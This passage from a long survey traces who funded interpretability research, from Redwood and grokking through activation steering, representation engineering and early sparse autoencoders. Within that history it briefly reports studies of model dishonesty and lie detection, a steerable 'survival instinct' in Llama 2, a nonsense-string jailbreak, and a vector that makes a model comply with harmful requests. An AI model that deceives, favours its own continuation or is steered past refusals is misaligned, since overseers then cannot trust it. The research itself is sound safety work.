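Nanda sided with Redwood in the discussion of this second question. He did not think Open Philanthropy would have given much more to those groups if Redwood had not existed, because it was short of time to evaluate grants rather than short of money. Another participant pointed out that evaluating Redwood had also taken up that time. An Open Philanthropy staff member then gave an example of the shortage. In late 2022, Steinhardt sent a list of academics worth funding, but the staff member was busy with applications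 from people who had lost their FTX grants and did not follow up promptly.

The headline figure of $21 million exaggerates the difference. It includes the cost of the Constellation office, and the critics agreed to use $14 million instead. Even that is too high for the research they were judging, because roughly $6 million of the August 2022 grant was for the period after they wrote. Without that money and the office's share of the rest, Redwood had around $10 million for its own work over about two years. This is more than the critics thought the research should have cost, but not vastly more. That money also paid for at least six research projects and several training programmes, not just one paper.

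The comparison also sets an organisation's whole budget against the cost of a single success. Suppose a fund gives 50 researchers $50,000 each, and one of them produces a famous result. That researcher's grant was $50,000, but the fund spent $2.5 million to get the result. Comparing each side's best paper does not correct for this, because the best of several hundred independent and academic projects will usually look better than the best of six, even if the typical project is no better. A fair test would count the independent researchers whose FTX grants led to nothing notable, which the critics did not attempt.

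The $17,000 figure is misleading for a similar reason. It covers only the discovery of the algorithm. Turning that discovery into a peer-reviewed paper took several more months and help from four other people, two of them at a university. Nanda has written that Steinhardt joined only after the core research was finished, but that his help with the write-up was valuable. The figure also leaves out Nanda's training at Anthropic. Redwood used Anthropic's published methods too, so some of that uncounted cost applies to both papers, but none of Redwood's authors had helped develop those methods at Anthropic, as Nanda had.

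The critics are right in a narrower sense, since the grokking paper shows that an important result in interpretability did not need an institution with a large budget, at least in 2022, when one person could still find an unexplained phenomenon in a network small enough to understand completely. The paper can't show that Redwood's circuit could have been found as cheaply, because GPT-2 small is a much larger and messier network. It also can't show how much a funder should expect to pay for the next result of this quality.

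Nanda *states* in his August 2022 acknowledgments that a philanthropic grant from the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme directly supported his original research. The amount and the months it covered are *not established*, nor is whether he also used his own savings. Academic funds probably paid for Chan's and Steinhardt's work on the later paper (*inferred* from their affiliation with Berkeley). Some of that money may have been philanthropic, because Open Philanthropy gave Steinhardt's group $1.1 million over three years, but there is no record that this grant funded the paper. How Lieberum and Smith supported themselves is *not established*. Anthropic provided upstream support through Nanda's mentorship, as he *states*, and OpenAI provided it through the discovery of grokking, as *inferred* from where its discoverers worked.

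## Activation steering

Nanda and colleagues confirmed how their network added numbers by removing parts of its activations and checking which answers changed. Activation steering uses the same kind of access for a more practical purpose. A researcher changes a language model's text in a chosen way, such as making it friendlier, by adding a direction to the model's activations as it writes. The model's parameters stay the same, and the researcher doesn't have to work out its algorithm first.

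Four groups published similar methods in 2022 and 2023. One was at a non-profit institute, one was at Harvard University, one was a loose team led by an independent researcher, and in the fourth, half the authors listed Anthropic as their affiliation.

### "Love" minus "Hate"

The simplest method is the one that Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, call activation addition. It starts with two short prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate". The model reads each prompt separately, and the researcher saves the residual stream as it enters a chosen layer L. The difference between the two is the steering vector:

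v = h("Love") − h("Hate")

The model then reads the user's prompt as usual until it reaches layer L. There the researcher adds a multiple of the vector,

h′ = h + c · v

and lets the remaining layers run. The coefficient c sets the strength of the push, and a negative c pushes the other way.

The team first demonstrated this in May 2023 on GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a stream of 1,600 numbers per token. They gave it the prompt "I hate you because". One continuation began "you're a coward" without steering, but "you're a wonderful person" with steering at L = 6 and c = 5.

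Both short prompts begin with the same start-of-text marker, whose activations cancel in the subtraction. The rest of the vector directly changes the residual stream only at the first word or two of "I hate you because", and this change affects later tokens through attention.

Subtracting "Hate" is important because the activations for "Love" reflect more than the idea of love, such as the fact that the text is a single word long. Subtraction removes much of what the two prompts have in common. When Turner and colleagues added "Love" alone, at layer 10 with a coefficient of 3, GPT-2-XL still called the other person "a jerk".

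### Measuring the effect

Striking examples are easy to select. Turner and colleagues generated three continuations for each example and printed the pair they found most convincing. They also dropped one of their twelve best vectors because its first results were poor. Some vectors never worked, and the team spent an hour trying to find one that made the model write in French, without success.

The main test on GPT-2-XL used a vector made from "weddings" minus a blank. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered continuations contained words about weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The group also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The vector lowered perplexity by 12.5% on sentences about weddings and left it almost unchanged on other sentences.

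To check whether the vector simply inserts a hidden word, the group put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead. This helped with the wedding sentences about as much as the vector did, but it raised perplexity on the other sentences by 13%. The prompt is unrealistic, so the test provides little evidence about whether steering beats good prompting.

A second experiment tested the suspicion more directly. A vector made from "Anger" minus "Calm" at layer 20 made the model's output abusive. When the researchers instead added the raw embeddings of the two words at layer 20, the effect almost vanished. Most of the vector's effect must therefore come from the processing in the first 20 layers.

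The team later tested whether the "Love" minus "Hate" vector could make newer models continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-3, the share of positive continuations rose from 41.7% to 66.9%. The text also became less relevant to the review and scored about two and a half times worse on the team's measure of fluency.

Turner and colleagues describe this as the best result of any method so far. The comparison is not quite even, because the rival methods ran on older models. On Meta's older OPT model, a method called PREADD produced positive continuations 62.4% of the time, and activation addition did so 56.4% of the time. But PREADD's text was much less fluent, so activation addition may still have been more useful.

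Adding numbers to the intermediate results of most programs would produce nonsense, but the steered models still wrote recognisable text with the intended slant. This is evidence that some features are directions and that the model uses them. It is stronger evidence than being able to read a feature from the activations, because the researchers changed the activations along a direction and saw the behaviour change, but it covers only the prompts they tried.

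### Three other ways to find a vector

A year before the GPT-2-XL demonstration, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, had asked whether some vector could make a frozen model write any sentence they chose. They used the smallest GPT-2 and searched for the vector by training. Starting from random numbers, they adjusted a vector z to maximise

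Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

which is the log probability of the target sentence x when z is added to the activations.

When they added the z found by the search in the middle of the network, the model reproduced the target sentences almost perfectly. It scored over 99 on BLEU, which measures overlap between texts and gives 100 for an exact match. It did much worse on random strings of tokens, so the vectors relied on what the model had learned about language rather than just storing the sentences.

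Subramani and colleagues also subtracted the average vector for 100 negative restaurant and business reviews from the average for 100 positive ones, then added a multiple of the difference to the vector for a new sentence. When the multiple was large enough, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". The drawback is that every sentence needs its own round of training, while activation addition needs only a few runs of the model.

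In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make language models answer more truthfully. They noticed that a simple classifier could often detect from a model's activations whether an answer was true, even on questions the model answered wrongly. In Meta's LLaMA-7B, the classifiers were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers.

They trained one classifier for each attention head, on true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to attract common misconceptions. The best head reached 83.3% accuracy, and many did no better than chance. The intervention changes only the most accurate heads:

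new output = output + α · σ · θ

Here θ is a direction from false towards true answers, σ measures how much the head's activations normally vary along it, and α sets the strength. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

A model can score well on truthfulness by answering "I have no comment" every time, so Li and colleagues also measured how informative the answers were. They found a trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness that depends on the steering strength α. The gains on three other sets of questions were smaller. The direction may therefore have more to do with avoiding popular misconceptions than with truth in general, and the group did not claim to cover every meaning of "truth".

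Panickssery's method, contrastive activation addition, is closest to Turner's. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds. Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question, once with the answer that shows a behaviour and once with the answer that shows its opposite. If a(p, +) and a(p, −) are the activations at the answer letter, the vector is the average difference over all N questions:

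v = (1/N) · Σ [a(p, +) − a(p, −)]

Averaging removes much of the noise that comes from any one question. The researchers then add v at every position after the user's prompt.

They tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, including "survival instinct", a tendency to choose answers that favour the model's continued existence. In the 13-billion-parameter version, such answers had an average probability of 0.35. Adding the vector raised this to 0.63, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.28. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), adding the vector barely changed the multiple-choice scores.

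### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Steering would matter less if prompting gave the same result. Panickssery and colleagues compared their vectors with system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the vector alone raised the score more than the prompt alone for four of the seven behaviours, and less for the other three. Combining the two often worked best. For survival instinct, the score was 0.52 with the prompt alone and 0.78 with both.

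Fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples, was also effective. For sycophancy, however, the effect of fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions did not carry over to open-ended questions, whereas the effect of steering did. Adding a vector on top of fine-tuning pushed three of the seven behaviours further in both directions. In at least one case the result was odd, because the vector for refusing requests made a fine-tuned model refuse less.

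Steering is slightly cheaper than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two graphics processors, while producing a vector took less than five minutes on one. Neither is a serious expense for a laboratory. The practical limit on steering is that large multiples of a vector make the text worse.

In January 2025, Wu and colleagues published a larger comparison, *AxBench*, a benchmark in which a model has to follow an instruction while working a given concept into its answer. It mainly evaluated steering with features from sparse autoencoders, which did worse than simple alternatives. The result counts against sparse autoencoders as a source of steering vectors, but not against steering a model by adding a vector.

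In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply that the benchmark underrated these features. When they used labelled examples to choose and label the features, steering performed nearly as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that served as the reference. This only partly defends the features, since one attraction of sparse autoencoders is that they find features without labels. Both work at the Technical University of Denmark, so academic funds probably paid for the research.

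Steering has nonetheless become a standard tool. Barez and colleagues list it among the safety applications of interpretability, as a practical way to control model behaviour. Companies have worked on it too, as the Anthropic affiliations on the Llama 2 steering paper indicate.

### The money behind the four methods

Subramani and Peters worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up and financed. Suresh worked at Arrive Bio, a company in San Francisco. The paper lists no funder, but two of the three authors were at the institute, so it very probably paid for most of the work. The institute's money originally came from philanthropy, but not from the AI safety donors who appear in most of the other cases.

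Five Harvard researchers wrote the truthfulness paper. They state that two grants from the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic science, partly supported the work. Harvard salaries and studentships are the most likely source of the rest.

Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas wrote this paper with three others. The larger of their two known philanthropic grants came seven months after it, and nothing connects the smaller grant to the paper.

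The published paper on activation addition gives little indication of who paid for the work. The October 2024 version lists Alex Turner and David Udell as independent researchers. The other five authors list the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that works on AI risk), the University of Bristol, the firm Arb Research, MATS and Anthropic. The acknowledgments list more than twenty people but no funder.

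The first write-up, from May 2023, ends by crediting a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. The paper leaves out the credit, as also happened with Nanda's research on grokking. Unlike FTX, the Long-Term Future Fund had not collapsed, so such credits evidently get lost for more ordinary reasons too.

The grant covered the earlier and more original part of the project. Turner had the idea, ran the team and found many of the vectors. Monte MacDiarmid wrote most of the main code, Udell wrote and edited much of the text, Lisa Thiergart worked on theory and on where to add the vectors, and Ulisse Mini handled infrastructure. Gavin Leech and Juan Vazquez joined for the paper. Leech designed new experiments, and Vazquez ran the sentiment and toxicity tests. The first write-up doesn't list the grant's size or recipients.

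The 2024 version lists MacDiarmid under Anthropic, but that doesn't show that he worked there in early 2023. He may be the "Monte MacDiarmind" in the early copy of Open Philanthropy's April 2022 awards, but nothing connects that award to this work.

Computing can't have cost much. The paper lists a workstation with an Nvidia RTX A5000, a graphics card that a small office could afford, and the method involves no training. Most of the grant probably paid for people's time.

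"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" has six authors. Nina Panickssery, Meg Tong and Evan Hubinger list Anthropic as their affiliation, Nick Gabrieli lists Harvard, Julian Schulz lists the University of Göttingen, and Turner lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley. Anthropic probably paid for some of the work, but the affiliations alone don't show who funded Panickssery while she worked on it.

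All four groups also benefited from using models that companies had paid to train. OpenAI paid for GPT-2, and Meta paid for OPT and the LLaMA models. Panickssery and colleagues took most of their questions from datasets that Anthropic had published for evaluating models.

### How a MATS project is paid for

Mini's affiliation, MATS, does not identify the several parties that pay for the work. Donors indirectly pay for the participant's time by funding the stipend, and may also pay for computing, either through MATS or separately. The mentor often has a job elsewhere, and if the employer is an AI company, it in effect contributes the hours the mentor spends on supervision.

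The work on copy suppression in GPT-2 small, which Nanda supervised, followed this pattern. Readers might have called it a Google project or an independent one, depending on whether they saw only Nanda's affiliation or only the junior authors.

Nanda now provides grants as well as supervision. He leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and is also a regrantor on Manifund, a website through which donors fund projects. As a regrantor, he chooses which projects get the donated money but can't withdraw it for personal use. In 2022 he had himself received a grant through FTX's regranting.

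His public page lists about $657,000 received and $587,000 paid out. One payment of $16,047 bought four MATS participants about $4,000 of computing each so they could scale up a new method before a conference deadline. Another, of $19,200, went to a project in the tenth MATS round on "subliminal learning", the transfer of traits between models through seemingly unrelated training data. The project's title includes the name "Neel", so he probably supervised it too.

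If so, Nanda chose the project, supervised it and directed donated money to it while working for Google. The payment is still philanthropic because Google did not supply it, and only Nanda's working hours would count as part of a lab budget. The page lists the large deposits under "Manifund Bank" and does not name the original donors.

There is a good case for letting a mentor make such decisions. The mentor already knows whether a method looks promising, and four people with a deadline can't wait months for a foundation to review an application. But the mentor may also be a co-author of the resulting paper and has an interest in the project's success. An outside grantmaker would have less stake in the result, but would be slower and less well informed. Publishing each payment, as Manifund does, at least lets others see the mentor's connection to the project.

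The two payments for MATS projects make up about 6% of what Nanda has given away. The largest payment, $200,000, went to Forethought, a research organisation, and others supported AI forecasting, software for interpretability research and a fellowship for bloggers. He also gave $55,000 for four to six months of independent research on sparse autoencoders. Someone living on that grant could accurately sign a paper as an independent researcher, even though a Google employee had chosen the project.

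### Attribution by method

The evidence differs for each of the four methods:

- **Latent steering vectors.** The Allen Institute for AI paid for most of the work (*inferred* from the affiliations), with money that was philanthropic in origin. Who paid for Suresh's share is *not established*.
- **Inference-time intervention.** Academic funds from the National Science Foundation paid for part of it (*stated*), and Harvard probably paid for much of the rest (*inferred*). Any philanthropic contribution is *not established*.
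- **Activation addition.** A philanthropic grant from the Long-Term Future Fund supported the original research (*stated* in the first write-up). The amount, the recipients and the funding of the later experiments are *not established*.
- **Contrastive activation addition.** Anthropic's lab budget probably covered part of the work (*inferred* from three of the six affiliations). Who supported Panickssery during the research, and who paid the authors outside Anthropic, is *not established*.

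Among the four groups, only Turner and Udell can accurately be called independent, and only for their work on activation addition. They were independent in their employment, but a fund supported the project. The other members of their team list five different organisations.

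## Representation engineering

Each of the four steering methods began with a practical aim, such as a kinder tone or more truthful answers. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) expanded steering into a general programme with two parts, reading and control. Reading finds the direction that represents a concept, such as honesty, and uses it to monitor a model. Control changes the model's activations along that direction.

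Zou and colleagues call the approach top-down. They start with a concept and look for a pattern across a whole layer, whereas circuit researchers start with heads and neurons and try to build up to behaviour. Zou and colleagues doubt that circuits could ever explain a network completely, partly because some networks keep working when researchers remove entire layers. That is weak evidence against circuits, since the backup heads in GPT-2 small explain the same kind of resilience at the circuit level.

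### Reading a concept from a layer

The reading procedure is called linear artificial tomography, by analogy with a brain scan. For honesty it works like this:

1. Take a set of true statements. Put each one after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and again after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one.
2. Run the model on both versions and save its activations at a chosen layer, at every token of the statement.
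3. Subtract the activations of one version from those of the other, rescale the differences, and compute their first principal component, which is the direction along which they vary most. This is the reading vector v.
4. To score new text with activations h, calculate h · v.

For a concept such as truthfulness, the researchers ask the model how truthful an answer is and save the activations only at the last token of the question. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough.

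Step 3 involves a small trick. The differences are

dᵢ = (−1)ⁱ · (hᵢ(honest) − hᵢ(dishonest))

so every second one has its sign flipped. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, and without the flips the average would contain the very direction one is looking for. Suppose that a layer has two dimensions, honesty lies along the first, and two unflipped differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which is only noise. If one flips the second difference to (−3, 1), the average is (0, 1). Subtracting that leaves (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and the principal component is the honesty direction.

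Zou and colleagues call the procedure unsupervised because finding the direction needs no labelled examples. But a principal component has no built-in positive end, so they use a few labels to decide which end means "true" and to choose the layer. For honesty, they can tell which version is which from the two instructions.

### Honesty in LLaMA-2

The main experiments used the chat versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 and the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about which misconceptions are common. In the standard test, the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. The models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 31.0%, 35.9% and 29.9%. When the researchers instead picked the option that scored highest along the truthfulness direction, accuracy rose to 58.2%, 54.2% and 69.8%. They found the direction using only six sample questions, each with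 a true and a false answer.

The improvement is smaller against a second baseline, in which the models rated each option's truthfulness in words and scored 32.2%, 50.3% and 59.2%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction scored only about four points higher than the ratings, and a direction found from a different set of examples scored slightly lower than them.

Zou and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, asserting what is true, from honesty, asserting what one believes. They conclude that the models often know the right answer and are being dishonest. The results show that the activations contain information the standard test misses. But calling the models dishonest assumes that the direction represents what they believe, and a model trained to predict text may rate a misconception as probable simply because people often write it.

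The group then tried to raise the standard score by intervening in the two smaller models:

| Intervention | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Activation addition (modified) | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Low-rank adaptation | 42.3% | 47.5% |

The contrast vector is the difference between the model's activations when told to give a truthful answer and when told to give an untruthful one. Turner and colleagues used a similar subtraction, but the contrast vector is recalculated for every question, which more than triples the computing needed to run the model. Low-rank adaptation avoids this extra computing by training small additional matrices to reproduce the effect. Simply telling the model to be truthful did not help.

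The paper's headline gain of 18.1 percentage points came from the contrast vector in the larger model. In the smaller model, the reading vector did only slightly better than activation addition. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting the vector to each question, and much less from the principal component.

### Does the model use the direction?

A direction can predict a label without affecting the model's behaviour. In the group's own work on Vicuna-13B, another chat model, a direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed above 90% when the researchers added a string of nonsense that makes the model comply, even though the model then refused only 16% of harmful requests.

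The direction may also represent something slightly different from its label. The honesty vector identified which instruction the model had received with over 90% accuracy, and the group used it to build a lie detector. The detector reacted to lies, but also to passages in which the model only discussed what might happen if it lied, so the vector may partly track the topic of lying.

Zou and colleagues therefore propose four kinds of test: whether the direction predicts the concept, whether strengthening or weakening it changes behaviour, whether removing it harms performance, and whether restoring it afterwards repairs the damage. They applied the first three to "utility", roughly how pleasant a situation is, in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, and compared five ways of finding the direction. To remove a direction v, one subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

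h′ = h − (h · v / |v|²) · v

Logistic regression, a classifier trained on labels, predicted utility best, but its direction had little or no effect on what the model wrote. Subtracting "Hate" from "Love" gave a direction that predicted and steered well, but removing that direction made no noticeable difference. The principal component did well on all three tests of prediction, steering and removal. The best method overall was the difference between the average activations for pleasant and unpleasant situations, which needs labels but is even simpler.

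The best-controlled experiment tested memorised quotations. LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters completed 89.3% of famous quotations word for word. Subtracting a memorisation direction lowered the rate to 47.6%, or to 37.9% with a direction found from the opening lines of books. Vectors with the same numbers in random order left the rate at 85% or more. Accuracy on the years of historical events fell by only one percentage point, so the intervention had not simply damaged the model.

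These tests answer the objection fairly well for utility and memorisation. The evidence for honesty is weaker, because the group added and subtracted the honesty vector but did not report the effect of removing it. A direction can also have effects its name doesn't suggest. Adding a happiness vector to the 13-billion-parameter chat model raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 100%.

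### Finding truth without labels

The closest forerunner came from Berkeley ten months earlier. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones without using true/false labels. They relied on the fact that a statement and its opposite can't both be true.

The method starts from yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, and completes each one with both answers. From the activations for every "yes" version it subtracts the average over all of them, and it does the same for the "no" versions, so that the words "yes" and "no" don't give the difference away. It then trains a small classifier that assigns each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), by minimising the average over all questions of

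[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1. Setting both to 0.5 would satisfy this term, so the second term pushes the smaller one towards 0.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, the method reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one option. A classifier trained with labels reached 83.7%. In one model, UnifiedQA, an introduction full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the method's accuracy.

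The formula has no term for truth, so any property that one version of each pair has and the other lacks would score equally well, such as whether the author of a text would agree with the statement. The method also doesn't determine which side is "true", so the researchers used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. They did not test the method on models that deliberately deceive, the case that worried them most.

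Their paper also includes a simpler variant, which takes the first principal component of the differences between the paired activations. This variant reached 70.1%, almost as good as the full method, and is essentially step 3 of the later reading procedure.

### How much was new

Zou and colleagues say that they "identify and characterize the emerging area", which is fair, since their paper partly gave a name to existing practice. Jeffrey Elman used principal components in 1991 to follow a small network's internal states from word to word, as Barez and colleagues recount. In 2018, Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and others used directions to test image networks for concepts. Adding vectors to a language model was also established by the time Zou and colleagues published their paper.

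The question templates improved accuracy. On six sets of questions, the reading procedure averaged 82% with Microsoft's DeBERTa model, against 69% for the method of Burns and colleagues. The principal component probably doesn't explain that gap, because in the earlier paper it did slightly worse than the full method on the same model. In the utility experiment, accuracy fell sharply when Zou and colleagues showed the model only the situations, without the question.

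The contrast vector and the low-rank training were also new, at least in this form, as was the attempt to study honesty, morality, emotion, bias and memorisation in a single paper with one procedure and a common set of causal tests. Circuit researchers had seldom tried to cover so much. Because the paper covered so many topics, most got only a few experiments.

### The Center for AI Safety

*Representation Engineering* has 21 authors and no funding statement or acknowledgments. Eleven authors list the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, as an affiliation, and seven of them list no other. The other affiliations are Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Stanford, Cornell, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Illinois and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Zou lists both the Center and Carnegie Mellon and gives a Carnegie Mellon email address. A note marks five others as equal contributors, three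 of whom list only a university.

The Center for AI Safety's article for general readers, *Representation Engineering*, presents the work as the Center's own research. Given this and the authors' affiliations, the Center was very probably the largest direct funder.

The Center for AI Safety's known income was philanthropic. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5,160,000 in November 2022. Open Philanthropy gave another $4,025,729 in general support in 2023, and an "exit grant" of $1,866,559 in October 2023, the month the paper appeared. It also gave $1,433,000 for a fellowship for philosophers and research prizes, but that grant has no apparent connection with the paper.

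Open Philanthropy's November 2022 money clearly came in time for this paper and very likely helped pay the Center's staff. But it was general support, so it can't be tied to this paper specifically, and Open Philanthropy was not the Center's only large donor.

FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to the Center in 2022, more than Open Philanthropy's grant that November. The figure comes from a motion in FTX's bankruptcy case, reported in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). FTX's new management filed it on 25 October 2023, a few weeks after the paper came out, to learn about the payments and any related contracts. Nover, in *Hard Numbers*, attributes the gift to Sam Bankman-Fried personally and reports that the management was considering whether it could recover the money.

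It is *not established* whether the Center spent the $6.5 million, returned it or set it aside in case of a claim. If the Center spent some of it on salaries before the paper was finished, FTX would be one of the paper's indirect funders. If the Center kept the money in reserve, Open Philanthropy's share of the funding would be larger.

The Center for AI Safety also offers outside researchers free computing. It describes a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 processors with a support team, intended for people who can't afford to work with large models. The cluster consists of 32 machines in Oracle's cloud, according to the Center's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. One *Copy Suppression* author used computing time from the Center, so its donors have also supported interpretability research by people outside its staff.

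It is *not established* who paid for the cluster or whether Zou and colleagues used it. Open Philanthropy's general support, the FTX money or a discount from Oracle could have covered its cost. Their reading procedure needs no training and only a few dozen examples, and the low-rank training took at most 80 steps, so salaries probably cost more than computing. Meta supported the work indirectly by training and releasing LLaMA-2.

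### A fellowship behind a university address

A foundation supported one of the two joint first authors in Burns and colleagues' team. According to the acknowledgments, Burns, who shared first authorship with Haotian Ye, "is supported by an Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship". The affiliations don't show this funding, since Burns, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt list Berkeley and Ye lists Peking University.

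The others' salaries or studentships probably came from their universities. Steinhardt's group had received support from Open Philanthropy since March 2022, but no record ties it to this paper. The authors also thank Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, for suggestions and "resources" early in the project. These resources may have been computing time, possibly provided by Anthropic, but the acknowledgments don't specify.

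*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, a follow-up from December 2023, has a much clearer funding statement. In one sentence, it thanks two companies, Stability AI and CoreWeave, along with Open Philanthropy and the New Science Foundation, for funding the work.

### The approach since 2023

The name was still in use in 2025, when the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* kept the division into reading and control and treated contrasting pairs of inputs as the defining technique. Barez and colleagues consider the approach part of mechanistic interpretability. Zou and colleagues would probably have objected in 2023, when they argued that it was not applied mechanistic interpretability, "just as biology is not applied chemistry".

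In a later talk, *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Zou presented the method alongside circuit breaking, a newer technique meant to make models harder to trick into harmful answers. He argues that top-down methods can make systems already in use safer.

The company Gray Swan AI also has a page on the 2023 paper *Representation Engineering*, which it describes as a step in its own research. None of the paper's 21 authors listed Gray Swan as an affiliation, so the page is no reason to credit the company with funding the paper.

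University researchers such as Jørgensen and Hansen continue to work on control, probably with academic funds. Berkeley still receives philanthropic money. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) records a grant of $2,587,634 over three years from May 2025 for computing in Steinhardt's laboratory. The grant covers AI safety research in general, so it may or may not pay for more work on finding truth in activations.

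### Who paid for the two papers

The Center for AI Safety probably paid for the largest share of *Representation Engineering* (*inferred* from the authors' affiliations and the Center's description). Its money very probably came from philanthropy (*inferred* from its known income), but how much came from Open Philanthropy, FTX and any other donors is *not established*. Academic funds probably covered part of the university authors' time (*inferred* from their affiliations).

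Burns states that a fellowship from Open Philanthropy supported him for the earlier paper. Academic funds probably supported his co-authors, judging by their affiliations. The source of Kaplan's "resources" is not established.

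## Sparse autoencoders

Zou and colleagues chose a concept, such as honesty, before they searched for its direction. With sparse autoencoders, researchers find features first and work out afterwards what each one means. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to split a model's activations into a large number of features. If a layer holds more features than it has neurons, as the idea of superposition suggests, the autoencoder should be able to recover them individually.

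Four groups developed sparse autoencoders for transformers between 2021 and 2023, with money from companies, universities and donors. The largest sparse autoencoders of 2024 all came from three AI companies.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be a layer's activations at one token. An encoder turns x into a longer list c, with one coefficient for each feature, and a decoder uses c to rebuild x. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used the same matrix M for both steps:

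c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x′ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is the direction of one feature, and the rows together form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds up the results. Training minimises

L = |x − x′|² + α · Σᵢ cᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by α, is a penalty on the coefficients that pushes most of them to 0. Every direction must have length 1. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, the autoencoder could lower the penalty without switching any features off, by making the directions long and the coefficients tiny.

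Suppose that a layer has just two numbers, x = (3, 0.2), and that the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without a penalty, the best coefficients are 3 and 0.2. With one, the loss is lowest when each coefficient is smaller by α/2, or 0 if that would make it negative:

| α | Coefficients | Reconstruction error | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.95 and 0.15 | 0.005 | 2 |
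| 1 | 2.5 and 0 | 0.29 | 1 |

The stronger penalty leaves a single active feature, but it loses the 0.2 and reduces the 3 to 2.5. Researchers call this reduction shrinkage.

The penalty also helps when there are more features than dimensions. With a third direction, (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder can rebuild x = (3, 4) exactly using either coefficients of 3 and 4 on the first two directions or a coefficient of 5 on the third alone. The penalty is 7α in the first case and 5α in the second, so training favours the single feature.

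Nobody knows the right value of α for a real model. When Cunningham and colleagues varied it, error and sparsity changed smoothly, and no value stood out as the best. They took this as some evidence that activations have no single correct decomposition, though they would have needed many more experiments to confirm it.

### Facebook and Berkeley in 2021

Researchers described activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary before they used autoencoders to find those features. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to BERT, an early 12-layer language model from Google. It found the coefficients without an encoder, by solving a separate optimisation problem for every activation. This is too slow for the billions of activations that later projects used.

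One of their features responded to the word "left". At the bottom of the network it was active for every sense of the word, but by layer 4 its strongest activations all came from the verb, as in "the employees left". A simple classifier using only this feature's activation identified the verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. Another feature responded to measurements given in two units, such as "56 inches (140 cm)", which the group had not expected. A third responded to repeated passages, whatever their content. The group reported it nine months before Anthropic described induction heads.

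Yun and colleagues checked their interpretations by changing the text and seeing whether a feature stayed active. They did not test whether changing the features affected BERT's predictions, so they showed what the features respond to but not whether BERT uses them.

Yubei Chen and Yann LeCun listed Facebook AI Research and a university as affiliations, while Zeyu Yun and Bruno Olshausen listed only Berkeley. The paper's main text names no funder. Facebook and the universities probably shared the cost, and there is no sign of money from AI safety donors.

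### Conjecture's interim report

Anthropic's toy models of September 2022 gave researchers a reason to want such a method, and three months later a start-up with investors showed that a very simple one might do. In Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge made up artificial activations from twice as many features as there were dimensions. They then trained an autoencoder on the activations alone and compared the directions it found with the true ones:

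recovery = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ (gᵢ · fⱼ)

Here g₁ to gₙ are the true directions and the f's are the learned ones, all of length 1. The formula uses the most similar learned direction for each true one, so it equals 1 when every feature is matched perfectly.

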